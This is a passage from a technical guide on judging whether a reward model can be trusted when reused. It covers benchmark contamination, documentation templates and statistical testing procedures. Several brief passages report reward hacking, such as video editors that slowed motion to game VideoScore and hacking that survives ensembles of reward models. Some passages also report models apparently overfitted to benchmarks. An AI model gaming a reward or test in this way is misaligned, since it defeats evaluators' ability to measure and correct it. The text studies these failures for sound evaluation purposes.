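The organizers handled the risk well. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that the automatic ranking may be biased toward systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and says that the human ranking will replace it. The organizers also left out the learned metrics for Maasai and Bhojpuri because nobody had established that they were reliable in those languages. But the automatic ranking still decided which systems people would evaluate, so a good system that scored badly could have missed human evaluation.

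Teams that can't afford a full human evaluation can use the reward model only to select outputs, grade those outputs with other metrics, and have people check some of the results. For example, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) describes using a version of CometKiwi only to select translations, grading them with five other metrics, and having people evaluate the English-to-Japanese results. One of the five, XCOMET, is related to CometKiwi, so its results deserve less weight than the others'.

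### Benchmark prompts in training data

Evaluations of reward models can go wrong in a similar way if the models' training data contain the test prompts. Nathan Lambert, one of the creators of RewardBench, found the overlap that led Skywork to clean its early preference data. *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, which he posted under his GitHub name, natolambert, lists 673 benchmark prompts that share a run of at least seven words with prompts in the Skywork data. Of these, 530 are about mathematics or code.

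The overlap seems to have been accidental. Most of it came from a Magpie dataset, whose creators had a 405-billion-parameter Llama model write prompts from an empty template. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts and that the model reproduced them. A developer who trains on text from another model can therefore train on test prompts without opening the benchmark. Lambert published the list and flagged the affected models on the leaderboard.

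Skywork's corrected data, version 0.2, still overlap with the benchmark. The number of overlapping training prompts fell from 5,402 to 445, but the number of benchmark prompts with a match fell only from 673 to 460. Liu and colleagues removed overlapping prompts only from the main source and describe the rest as scattered and probably harmless. They also found 800 matching benchmark prompts in Preference 700K, an older dataset used to train many other reward models.

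The overlap doesn't appear to have inflated the scores. After retraining on the corrected data, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model rose from 92.5 to 93.1 on RewardBench, and its 27-billion-parameter model rose from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing every remaining match left the results almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with the benchmark's. Shared prompts are less harmful than shared answers and labels, since a model that has seen only the prompt still has to judge the responses. Even so, nobody could have known without retraining that the effect was small, and outsiders could find the overlap only because Skywork had published the data.

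### Tuning to a known benchmark

Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its prompts, for example by trying many data mixtures and keeping whichever scores best. Malik and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they compared scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores were less closely correlated for other developers' models than for the team's own, which they say may indicate "metric capture" by the first version.

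The evidence is suggestive at best. The outside models were trained with more varied methods, which alone could weaken the correlation. Leading models also score at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark, but this is weak evidence of tuning because the new test is harder by design. Most of its items have four responses instead of two, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A stronger safeguard against tuning is that about 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users.

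Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, tried a more direct test on Skywork's V2 models, whose training data are not public. The models' results had made him suspicious. For instance, Skywork reports that a V2 model with 1.7 billion parameters can beat one with 70 billion on every benchmark except the two versions of RewardBench.

Wang used 154 multiple-choice questions from JudgeBench, a test of whether scorers can recognize correct answers. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". He deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, which still stated the chosen answer. The change shouldn't affect which response is correct.

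| Skywork model | Original accuracy | After the deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, main version | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First series, data version 0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First series, data version 0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The first model in the table is the experimental version that beat Skywork's main one on all seven benchmarks. Without the repeated letters, it fell behind the main version. Wang takes this as a sign, though not proof, that the experimental version was overfitted to these questions. Its extra loss was about 12 to 14 questions. All five models lost accuracy, so the deletion may also have made the responses harder to judge for some other reason. The result does support Skywork's advice to keep the experimental version for research. Anyone who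 downloads the models can easily repeat the test, which needs only a benchmark with a removable quirk and a few similar models for comparison.

Wang recommends that leaderboards label models by whether their training data are public, and that some benchmarks keep their questions secret. Secrecy makes it harder to tune models to a benchmark, but it also stops outsiders from checking the labels. Many errors in reward model benchmarks were found only because people could read the items.

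### Borrowed scorers in published studies

*Enhancing Data Quality in Federated Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) used an off-the-shelf reward model from the OpenAssistant project to evaluate medical answers. The researchers drew 200 questions from a set of medical flashcards and used the model to score responses from about −5 to 5. The model had been trained on human feedback on answers to web questions, summaries and conversations with an assistant. This training could have led it to give higher scores to clear and helpful answers, but there is little reason to think that it led the model to give lower scores to answers with a wrong drug dose.

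The researchers don't mention checking this measure against human ratings of the medical answers when they describe it. They also used other measures, including multiple-choice medical exams and grades from GPT-4, which compared each response with the correct answer. Those results are better evidence about medical knowledge. Agreement between them and the reward model's scores would be only mildly reassuring, because a model can improve in style and accuracy at the same time.

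*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scorer that fits the task more closely. The researchers tried to reduce a model's tendency to repeat users' opinions, then measured its creativity, in part with a preference model from LitBench, a project on evaluating creative writing. A preferred story isn't necessarily more creative, though, and the description of the measures mentions no new human ratings of the stories. The study also includes a word test that needs no judge and gives a model a higher score when the nouns it lists are further apart in meaning. If both measures improve, the result is less likely to come from the preference model's biases.

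The reliability of existing metrics on a new task varies widely. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 48 existing metrics, including open reward models, and used human labels to pick the best one for each task. They measured agreement with people by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The best metric reached 0.327 on chatbot helpfulness, a task that some of the metrics were built for. On tasks that none of them were built for, the best metric reached only 0.193 for product descriptions, 0.138 for code completion and 0.074 for travel plans. The best metric may not have been a reward model in every case, but these figures show that even the best of a large collection may agree only weakly with people on an unfamiliar task.

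Ryan and colleagues did better by having a language model write new grading criteria for each task and using human labels to weight them. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, τ rose to 0.382 on product descriptions and 0.365 on travel plans. Gains leveled off at about 80 labels. A similar number is enough for a team that only wants to check a borrowed reward model, if the scorer is reasonably good. With 80 rated outputs and few ties, a τ of 0.33 would almost certainly be distinguishable from zero. Detecting a τ of 0.14 would usually take about 180 rated outputs, and a scorer that weak would be of little use for grading individual answers.

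## Writing the validity statement

A validity statement should tell people who did not run the tests which uses of the reward model are supported by evidence, which have failed and which nobody has tried. Earlier proposals for documenting AI models already include most of the parts such a statement needs, and official templates from the United States and the European Union now cover some of the same information.

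### Out-of-scope uses

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards with a section on intended use, which covers the main uses, the main users and out-of-scope uses. The out-of-scope entry was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. Developers use it to name tasks that people might confuse with the intended one and, where possible, to recommend a better model for those tasks. One example is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", a condition that a user can check by counting tokens.

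"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. The first, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, shows that limits on a model's use can follow directly from its labels. It rules out emotion detection because the labelers judged only how a face looked, not what the person felt. The second is for a model that predicts whether people will find a comment toxic, which makes it similar to a reward model. The model's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth did much better. A validity statement without a version number would therefore mislead users of one of these versions.

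Mitchell and colleagues also ask developers to list the factors that could affect performance and the factors they tested, and to explain any difference. For the smile detector, skin type and lighting could matter, but the test data had labels only for age and gender. Readers can compare the two lists to find the untested factors, which they could not learn from the results alone.

*Building Trust* (2024) points out that this format's section on intended use covers who should use a model and for what, but not how. That omission can matter for reward models because a scorer that helps when used to weight votes may not help when used to pick a single answer.

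### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document that developers keep revising while a system is in use, whereas a model card describes a model at one moment. The document has six sections: system details, the goals of the optimization, the people and institutions affected, implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. In the last section, developers say how often they will revisit the report and which events would make them revisit it sooner, such as a safety measure leaving its accepted range. They also log each change and the reason for it.

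Gilbert and colleagues argue that publishing a new model card with every version would not achieve the same thing as a Reward Report. Model cards leave out why the developers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would prove them wrong. Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that collected user feedback for later updates. Its Reward Report includes questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model and which outputs would lead Meta to take it offline.

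Two of the other questions suit reward models well. The first is under what conditions the measurements behind a reward are valid. The second is what cases of reward hacking are known in the same field and how the new system avoids them. For a video scorer, the answer to the second would now include the editors that slowed down motion after training with VideoScore.

The format is meant for someone who runs the system and can see how it is used. A developer who publishes a reward model's weights usually can't see what downloaders do with them, but can still name the events after which nobody should rely on the old tests, such as a new checkpoint. The team that trains a policy with the model is better placed to keep the running log.

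### Stating what the model should prefer

Lambert and colleagues, three of the researchers who wrote *Reward Reports*, later listed questions that developers should answer about their reward models. They ask how the choice of base model affects the scores. They also ask who the labelers were, whether the labelers followed the instructions or their own values, and whether the developers treated disagreement as noise or as information. Other questions are whether training raised the reward and whether the resulting policy behaves in the way the labeling instructions were meant to produce. They complain that many developers report only a final accuracy figure and leave out the learning curves, which could show whether the score kept rising after quality had stopped improving.

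They also call for recommendations on what a preference model "should and should not encode", and want users to see which preferences a model is meant to have. They accept that this may lower performance in the short term. The proposal goes further than stating an intended use, which names only a task. For example, two reward models could both be intended for customer service, even though one model's labelers preferred short answers and the other's preferred thorough ones.

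Lambert and colleagues are also concerned about reward models that companies never release. Outsiders can look for weaknesses in a closed chatbot by talking to it, but they can't probe the private reward model behind it. The company may use that reward model again to train its next chatbot. If the reward model was outside its domain of validity the first time, nobody outside the company could find out by testing it.

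### NIST's draft

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). NIST took comments until September 16 and plans to submit the final version to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. Following the guidance is voluntary.

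The draft applies to any type of AI model, so it covers a reward model released on its own. It also applies to public documentation of models that a company keeps private, so a company could use it to describe a reward model that exists only inside its training process, but the draft doesn't require it to. In the documentation of the finished chatbot, the reward model would most naturally come under the training protocol, which is an optional field.

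NIST's basic template requires little more than information that identifies the model. A more detailed default profile recommends stating the intended use and the test results. If developers document tests for several tasks separately, the profile requires them to say which task each set of results covers. This rule is useful for reward models because their developers often publish one average. The profile also recommends describing the labeling guidelines and the labelers in separate documentation for each training dataset, which would fill the largest gap in the reward model cards compared earlier.

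The field for out-of-scope uses is optional and covers only uses for which the model is "known to be inapplicable or inadvisable". A developer who has never tried a reward model on Portuguese doesn't know whether it works there, and so could leave the field empty. A reader might then assume that using the model on Portuguese is acceptable.

Reward model developers could close this gap by writing a specialized profile, which anyone may do for one kind of model. A profile can add fields and make optional ones required, but it can't relax the basic template. The reward model profile could require the labeling criterion, the sources of the test responses and a list of untested areas.

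### The EU's form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains a Model Documentation Form. Companies that sign the code can use the form to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. The table compares the form with NIST's default profile. "Downstream companies" are those that build AI systems on someone else's model.

| Information | NIST draft, default profile | EU form |
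|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Recommended | For authorities and downstream companies |
| Unsuitable uses | Optional | Developers may list restricted uses instead of intended ones |
| Earlier models it came from | Optional | For authorities and downstream companies, if the earlier model was general-purpose |
| Labeling methods | Recommended | For authorities only, on request |
| What training optimized for | Optional | For authorities only, on request |
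| Test results | Recommended | No field |
| Confidence intervals | Optional | No field |
| Untested areas | No separate field | No field |
| Updates | Versioning policy recommended, change log optional | Signatories update the form and keep old versions for ten years |

A downstream company that needs to know more about a model's limits can ask, and signatories promise to answer within 14 days except in unusual cases. But the company has to know what to ask, and the form's sample description of a training process mentions "a dataset of human preferences" but not a reward model.

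Most reward models probably fall outside these duties, which apply only to general-purpose AI models. The European Commission (2025) set out an indicative test in guidelines from the same month. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A reward model that outputs only a number generates none of these. A generative reward model writes text, but the Commission excludes models competent only at a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. A generative reward model that kept its base model's general abilities would be harder to classify. The guidelines are not binding.

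People who fine-tune someone else's model have another reason to expect no duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become responsible as providers only if they use more than a third of the original model's training computation. For a base model trained on 18 trillion tokens, that threshold is about 6 trillion tokens of further training. Skywork's main V2 reward models were trained on 26 million preference pairs. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per pair, one pass through them takes 52 billion tokens, less than 1% of the threshold. The AI Act also exempts many openly licensed models from these documentation duties.

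The Commission's guidelines don't make clear whether a company that turns its own general-purpose model into a reward model must cover the reward model in the original model's documentation. It might have to, because the guidelines treat a provider's further development of its own model after pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The guidelines say little about reward models used only inside training. They call them "auxiliary" and let developers exclude the computation spent on training them from a large model's total. This rule doesn't cover documentation, and the form doesn't ask about a reward model's scope, so the scope might appear only as a phrase in a general account of training that authorities have to request.

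### A template

The template below combines these proposals with the tests described in earlier sections, and is not a published standard. It also uses an idea from an undated forum post, *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, which proposes that developers link every performance claim to the version of the test data and the script that produced it.

| Entry | What to write | Closest earlier proposal |
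|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What "better" meant to the labelers, and what they put first when two aims conflicted | Lambert and colleagues, on what a model should encode |
| Tested prompts and languages | Subjects, difficulty, languages and lengths, with the source of the prompts | Mitchell and colleagues, on factors tested |
| Tested response sources | The models or people that wrote the test responses | Amironesei and Dunietz, on synthetic data |
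| Permitted uses | Best-of-N, voting, filtering, evaluation or reinforcement learning, with settings such as the largest N tested | *Building Trust*, on how to use a model |
| Known failures | Uses that a test has shown to fail, and any known reward hacking | Gilbert and colleagues, on failure modes |
| Untested areas | Likely uses without a conclusive test | Mitchell and colleagues, on relevant factors left untested |
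| Evidence | For each claim, the result, the baseline, the number of examples and a link to the test | *A Sketched Proposal*, on linked claims |
| Version and expiry | The exact checkpoint, the date, and the changes that call for new tests | Gilbert and colleagues, on update triggers |

The developer should then label each use "tested and works", "tested and fails" or "not tested", following a rule chosen before seeing the results. Suppose two percentage points over majority voting is the smallest gain worth having. A use works if the measured gain is at least two points and its lower 95% bound, the gain minus 1.64 standard errors, is above zero. It fails if the upper bound, the gain plus 1.64 standard errors, is below two points.

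Some tests will be too small to show whether a scorer works or fails. Their results belong under "not tested", with the figures shown, because the reader still needs to run a large enough test, just as if no test had been run. If developers put every disappointing result under "fails", they could reject a useful scorer because of a small test.

### A filled-in example

Here is the template for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, the mathematics process reward model that Zeng and colleagues tested in *VersaPRM*. It uses their results and one warning from Lee and colleagues' work on similar models.

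| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Whether each step of a solution is correct, according to the human labels in PRM800K |
| Tested prompts and languages | 2,059 English multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, in 14 categories |
| Tested response sources | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Permitted uses | Weighted voting among 16 solutions to a mathematics question, using each solution's lowest step score |
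| Evidence (tested and works) | Mathematics: 67.2% correct, against 62.4% for majority voting (150 questions) |
| Known failures (tested and fails) | Weighted voting outside mathematics and closely related subjects: a gain of 0.4 points (1,309 questions) |
| | Best-of-N: no gain over majority voting, even in subjects close to mathematics |
| | Warning from similar models: low accuracy on solutions that recover from a mistake |
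| Untested areas (not tested, or inconclusive) | Physics: a gain of 2.9 points (150 questions); chemistry: 2.0 points (150 questions) |
| | Other languages, proofs, solutions from other models, reinforcement learning |
| Version and expiry | The checkpoint tested in 2025; test again after a change of checkpoint, policy or method of combining step scores |

The weighted-voting labels follow the two-point rule, on the assumption that the two voting methods disagree on 10% of questions. The lower bound for mathematics is then 0.6 points, so the model passes narrowly. For the nine categories outside mathematics and related subjects, the upper bound is 1.8 points, which is below the two points required. This result applies to the nine as a group, not to any single category.

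"Not tested" here means only that the table has no results for a use. Others may have tested it, and a developer who keeps the statement up to date should add their results, including unfavorable ones.

The permitted use is much narrower than the label "mathematics reward model" suggests. Picking the best of 16 solutions is probably the most obvious use of such a model, but the table shows that a team should count votes instead.

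### From a vague sentence to a testable one

*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) gives an example of a vague limit from the model card for Falcon-180B, a large language model. The card's section on out-of-scope uses includes "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". This is sensible advice for any model, so it doesn't help readers identify limits specific to Falcon-180B. Readers also have to guess what counts as an adequate assessment.

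A vague sentence about a reward model might read:

> This model performs well on mathematical reasoning, but results may vary in other domains.

A testable replacement would be:

> When this model weighted votes among 16 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on 150 MMLU-Pro mathematics questions rose from 62.4% to 67.2%. On 1,309 questions outside mathematics and related subjects, the gain was 0.4 points.

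Anyone with the same questions and models can repeat the second test and might get a different answer. No result could contradict the first sentence. A sentence that sounds just as true with another reward model's name in it is vague and needs rewriting.

Limits should be stated specifically too. "May struggle with long inputs" could become "We tested no input longer than 4,096 tokens", if that is true. The second version gives readers a number to compare with their own data, without claiming that the model fails on longer inputs.

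### Objections

A validity statement only has to list the uses that the developer has tested. Every other use counts as "not tested" by default, which matters because nobody can foresee every use of a model that anyone can download. The developer should still name the most likely untested uses, because readers tend to overlook a default. For a popular reward model that scores English chat, these would include other languages, legal and medical answers, and the logs of AI agents.

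The worry that narrow statements will discourage harmless reuse is more convincing. Some of the most useful results on transfer came from reward models that worked outside their apparent scope. For example, Yin and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with Skywork's Llama-based reward model, and the policy improved greatly in conversation. If Skywork had forbidden use with other model families, it might have discouraged that experiment. Developers should therefore reserve outright warnings for uses that have failed a test or could do serious harm. For other uses, it is better to tell users to evaluate the model in a new domain before relying on it there, as OpenAI does in its summarization card.

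A developer may also lose users by being candid. A card that lists three failures looks worse than a rival's card that lists none, even if the rival ran no tests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and *A Sketched Proposal* invites readers to work out how they would game the format. A developer could run 20 tests and report only the five that went well. Links to the data and scripts let outsiders check the reported results but don't reveal the missing ones. Outside testers can add those and publish their own validity statement without the developer's permission.

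*A Sketched Proposal* estimates that a first card takes 4 to 10 hours and each update about an hour. These are guesses, and they seem to assume that most of the test results already exist. Language models can help with the writing. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes prompts for listing out-of-scope uses, situations in which people might misapply the model, and better alternatives. A language model can collect facts from a repository and suggest uses to test, but it can't supply the result of a test that nobody ran. A developer who publishes its output without checking it may end up with a card that looks complete but is partly invented.

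### Whether anyone reads the statement

The hardest objection to answer is that people don't read documentation. Someone who picks a reward model from a leaderboard may load it with three lines of code and never open the model's page.

Part of the answer is to let software read the statement. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend publishing a machine-readable version alongside the one for people, and they allow free text inside broad machine-readable fields. For the mathematics model, the main fields could look like this:

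```
checkpoint: Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM
language: en
response_source: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
default_status: not tested
results:
  - use: weighted voting
    subject: mathematics
    status: works
    questions: 150
  - use: best-of-N
    subject: mathematics
    status: fails
```

A program that loads the model could compare these fields with the user's settings and print a warning when someone selects best-of-N. If the file included a length limit, the program could also flag longer inputs. A search page could hide models that have no results for Korean. These checks work even if the user never opens the card, but only for conditions that a program can recognize. Software can count tokens and usually identify a language, but a person still has to read the entry on what the labelers considered a good answer and judge whether it suits a particular product.

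There is little direct evidence that documentation changes what users do. In the card-writing experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, downloads rose for some models and showed no clear change for the others, which gives developers some reassurance that detailed cards don't drive people away. But downloads don't show whether anyone used a model more appropriately, and a better card could attract people with unsuitable uses in mind. Other research has studied the people who write the documentation. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), for example, is about ways to nudge developers to document their models better.

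A more direct experiment would give two groups of developers the same reward model and the same tasks. One group would get a vague card and the other a statement listing tested, failed and untested uses. The researchers would then count how often each group used the model on tasks where it had failed, and how often each group avoided using it on tasks where it would have worked. The second count matters because a statement that deterred developers from good uses as well as bad ones would confirm the objection about harmless reuse.

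## Deciding whether to reuse a reward model

A validity statement describes tests on its author's prompts and policy, so a team with a different task usually needs to run its own test. Suppose an internet provider runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about faults and bills. Its team wants to use an open reward model, trained on English chat, for best-of-8 sampling. The steps below need about 200 labeled pairs, a second person's labels for 50 of them, and a trial with just over 100 comparisons. At two minutes per judgment, the labeling takes about 12 hours.

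### Compare the statement with the planned use

The team first writes down its own prompts, policy, criterion and use, then looks for each in the statement. This takes minutes if the statement follows the template in the previous section. If the statement reports a best-of-N failure on similar prompts, that is a good reason to stop and look for another model. More often, the statement won't cover anything like the planned use, or the model will have only a model card with little detail. The team should then treat the use as untested.

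The team should read the labelers' criterion most closely, because a reward model whose labelers preferred thorough answers will pick the wrong replies for customers who want a two-line fix. The team should also check the length limit and input format at this point, because a mistake in either would make every later result unreliable.

### Label 200 pairs from the policy

The team samples 200 real customer prompts and has its own chatbot write two responses to each, using the same settings as in production. It uses each prompt only once to keep the pairs independent, because ten pairs from each of 20 prompts would give much less information. Labelers choose the better response without seeing any scores, and a second person labels 50 of the pairs to measure how often people agree.

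Suppose the reward model agrees with the labelers on 140 of the 200 pairs. Its accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.032.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 64% to 76%. The whole range is above chance, but the true accuracy could be two in three or three in four.

### Compare it with a simple rule and an LLM judge

A reward model's 70% accuracy is unimpressive if always picking the longer response gets 68%. The team should therefore test a simple rule like this on the same pairs, along with an LLM judge that has the labelers' instructions and sees each pair in both orders.

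Suppose the judge gets 150 pairs right, or 75%. Both scorers are right on 125 pairs and both are wrong on 35. The reward model alone is right on 15, and the judge alone on 25. Only the 40 pairs where one scorer is right and the other is wrong help to tell them apart. By the exact McNemar test, 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 25 about 15% of the time, so the judge's lead could easily be chance. If one scorer fails to return a verdict on some pairs, the comparison should use only the pairs that both scored, as in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

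Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of pairs needed:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / (p₁ − p₂)²,

V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and ρ is the correlation between one scorer being right and the other being right. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

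In the example ρ is about 0.5, so telling 70% from 75% takes about 625 pairs. If the scorers' errors were unrelated, it would take about 1,250. Testing the scorers on different pairs would take the most labels, 2,500 in total, because each scorer would need its own 1,250 pairs. In 40 comparisons of language models on shared benchmark questions, Kotawala found that allowing for the pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

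With 200 pairs, the team can reliably detect only a difference of about nine points. Buying hundreds more labels to separate two scorers this close makes little sense unless the choice matters a great deal. The team can choose based on speed and price instead.

The judge needs checking against human labels too, because collecting more verdicts won't correct a judge that tends to favor the wrong system. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared LLM judges with human voters on 23 pairs of systems where the voters had a clear preference. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the human preference on 22 of the 23. Sonnet 5.5 failed on six pairs at every sample size tested, and a judge called Luna failed on 16.

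### Run a small trial and decide

A reward model's accuracy on random pairs doesn't show how good its best-of-8 picks are, so that use needs a separate trial. The chatbot writes eight answers to each of about 110 new prompts, and the reward model picks the best answer to each. People then compare that pick with one of the other seven, chosen at random, without knowing which is which. According to the calculation in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), about 114 comparisons give a 90% chance of telling a 65% win rate from 50%. Detecting a 55% win rate would take about 1,050. A team planning reinforcement learning needs the short training run described earlier instead of this trial.

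The team should write its decision rule before seeing any results. For example, it might decide to use the reward model if the model clearly beats the length rule and the lower end of its win-rate interval is above 55%. If the reward model's pick wins 75 of 114 comparisons, its win rate is 66%, with an interval of about 57% to 74%, which meets the second condition. The team could then reasonably choose the reward model over a judge that scored 75% on the labeled pairs but costs far more to run.

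### Fresh labels and disagreement between scorers

These results apply to one version of the chatbot and one period's questions. The most reliable check during use is to label a fresh random sample of the policy's current outputs, perhaps 50 pairs a month. A fall from 70% to 60% between two samples of 200 is just large enough to distinguish from chance. In reinforcement learning the policy changes much faster, so the team should sample after a fixed number of updates.

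Disagreement between reward models is easier to monitor because it needs no labels. The team can measure how often two reward models rank the same two responses in opposite orders, and compare that with the rate on the original 200 pairs. A rise suggests that the responses have become less similar to at least one model's training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation of several models' scores for the same purpose, which requires putting the scores on a common scale.

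Agreement between reward models is weak evidence that their scores are valid. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the scorers share. If every scorer gives two extra points to an answer with an invented reference, the scores look exactly as they would if the answer were two points better. Eisenstein and colleagues found this problem in practice. Combining several reward models, for example by averaging their scores, reduced reward hacking, and it worked better when the models differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. But some kinds of hacking survived because every model made similar errors.

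Adding more scorers of the same kind soon stops helping. If J scorers have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent scorers. With ρ = 0.5, five scorers are worth 1.67 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. The team would do better to find a second reward model with a different base model and different preference data.

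The team also should not label only the outputs on which scorers disagree. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, which found that a reward model's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty and found that none was consistently best, and that the size and earlier training of the underlying model mattered most.

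### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A third kind of check is meant to detect inputs unlike the reward model's training data. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, using an OpenAssistant reward model and pairs of English summaries. They translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

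| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did more harm than unfamiliar prompts. LeVine and colleagues also varied the degree of unfamiliarity by inserting, deleting or replacing random words. With light damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell as well and calibration became excellent. The labels may no longer have been right for badly garbled text, but the result for light damage is a warning that a reward model's confidence may give little sign of errors on text only slightly outside its range, which is where most reuse happens.

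Their detector combines the two scores in a pair:

S = −log(exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))).

S is supposed to be higher for less familiar inputs. When one familiar and one unfamiliar input were compared, S was higher for the unfamiliar one 73% of the time if only the responses were translated, 63% if only the prompt was, and 77% if both were. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the second reported measure has its usual definition, a cutoff that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would also accept 60% to 72% of unfamiliar ones.

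The formula may cause part of the weakness. Adding the free constant c to both scores lowers S by c. Zhou and colleagues found higher scores for languages with less web text, and those higher scores would lower S, so this detector would classify those languages as more familiar.

Later detectors use information beyond the scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. The method requires sample prompts and responses but no preference labels.

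They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and an OpenAssistant reward model. On grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 to 81.1%. The same network, trained only on GSM8K, also helped on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. At N = 512, accuracy there was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with both, and 22.1% with the penalty alone, so a team with results like these should drop the reward model.

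The detector partly rewards a familiar format. In one example, the penalized answer was wrong and also lacked the required final line. On MATH-500, no method scored above 13.6%, although Yin and colleagues measured 43.6% for the same language model on that test, so many of the failures in this experiment were probably due to format. For the internet provider, such a detector might flag a correct answer just because it was written as a numbered list. The detector is better suited to choosing outputs for people to inspect than to blocking outputs automatically.

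*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a reward model with a second output that labels each input as belonging to a category where the model's scores are good or one where they are poor. The second output could be useful for known weak areas, but someone has to identify those areas first.

### Restrict its use

If the reward model works for some inputs but not others, the simplest response is to use it only where it works. The provider might keep it for billing questions and send fault reports to an LLM judge. The team can use its own labels to judge where the model works, but accuracy estimates for small groups are unreliable. If 40 of the 200 pairs concern billing, a measured accuracy of 70% on them has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction. A team that spots a good or bad group after seeing the results should confirm it with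 new pairs.

### Adapt it without new labels

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, present DIAL, a method for teams that have preference labels for one task but only unlabeled text for another. One part of the model learns to identify which task a text comes from, using the model's internal representation of that text. The rest learns preferences from the labeled pairs while also learning to make the two tasks' representations indistinguishable. The hope is that whatever separates good responses from bad in the labeled task will also do so in the unlabeled one.

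The DIAL experiments used a two-billion-parameter model. In the table, "before" refers to a model trained only on the original task's labels, and the last column shows a model trained on labels for the new task.

| Change of task | Measure | Before | DIAL | Labels for the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | Accuracy | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
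| Formally rewritten Reddit answers to the original posts | Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten labeled safety pairs to the full dataset | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Short fragments of essays to whole essays | Rank correlation | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did as well as new labels when only the language changed. It closed about half of the gap for informal writing, but very little of it for whole essays. On essays, a simpler method that kept training the model to predict the text of preferred responses did slightly better, at 0.562.

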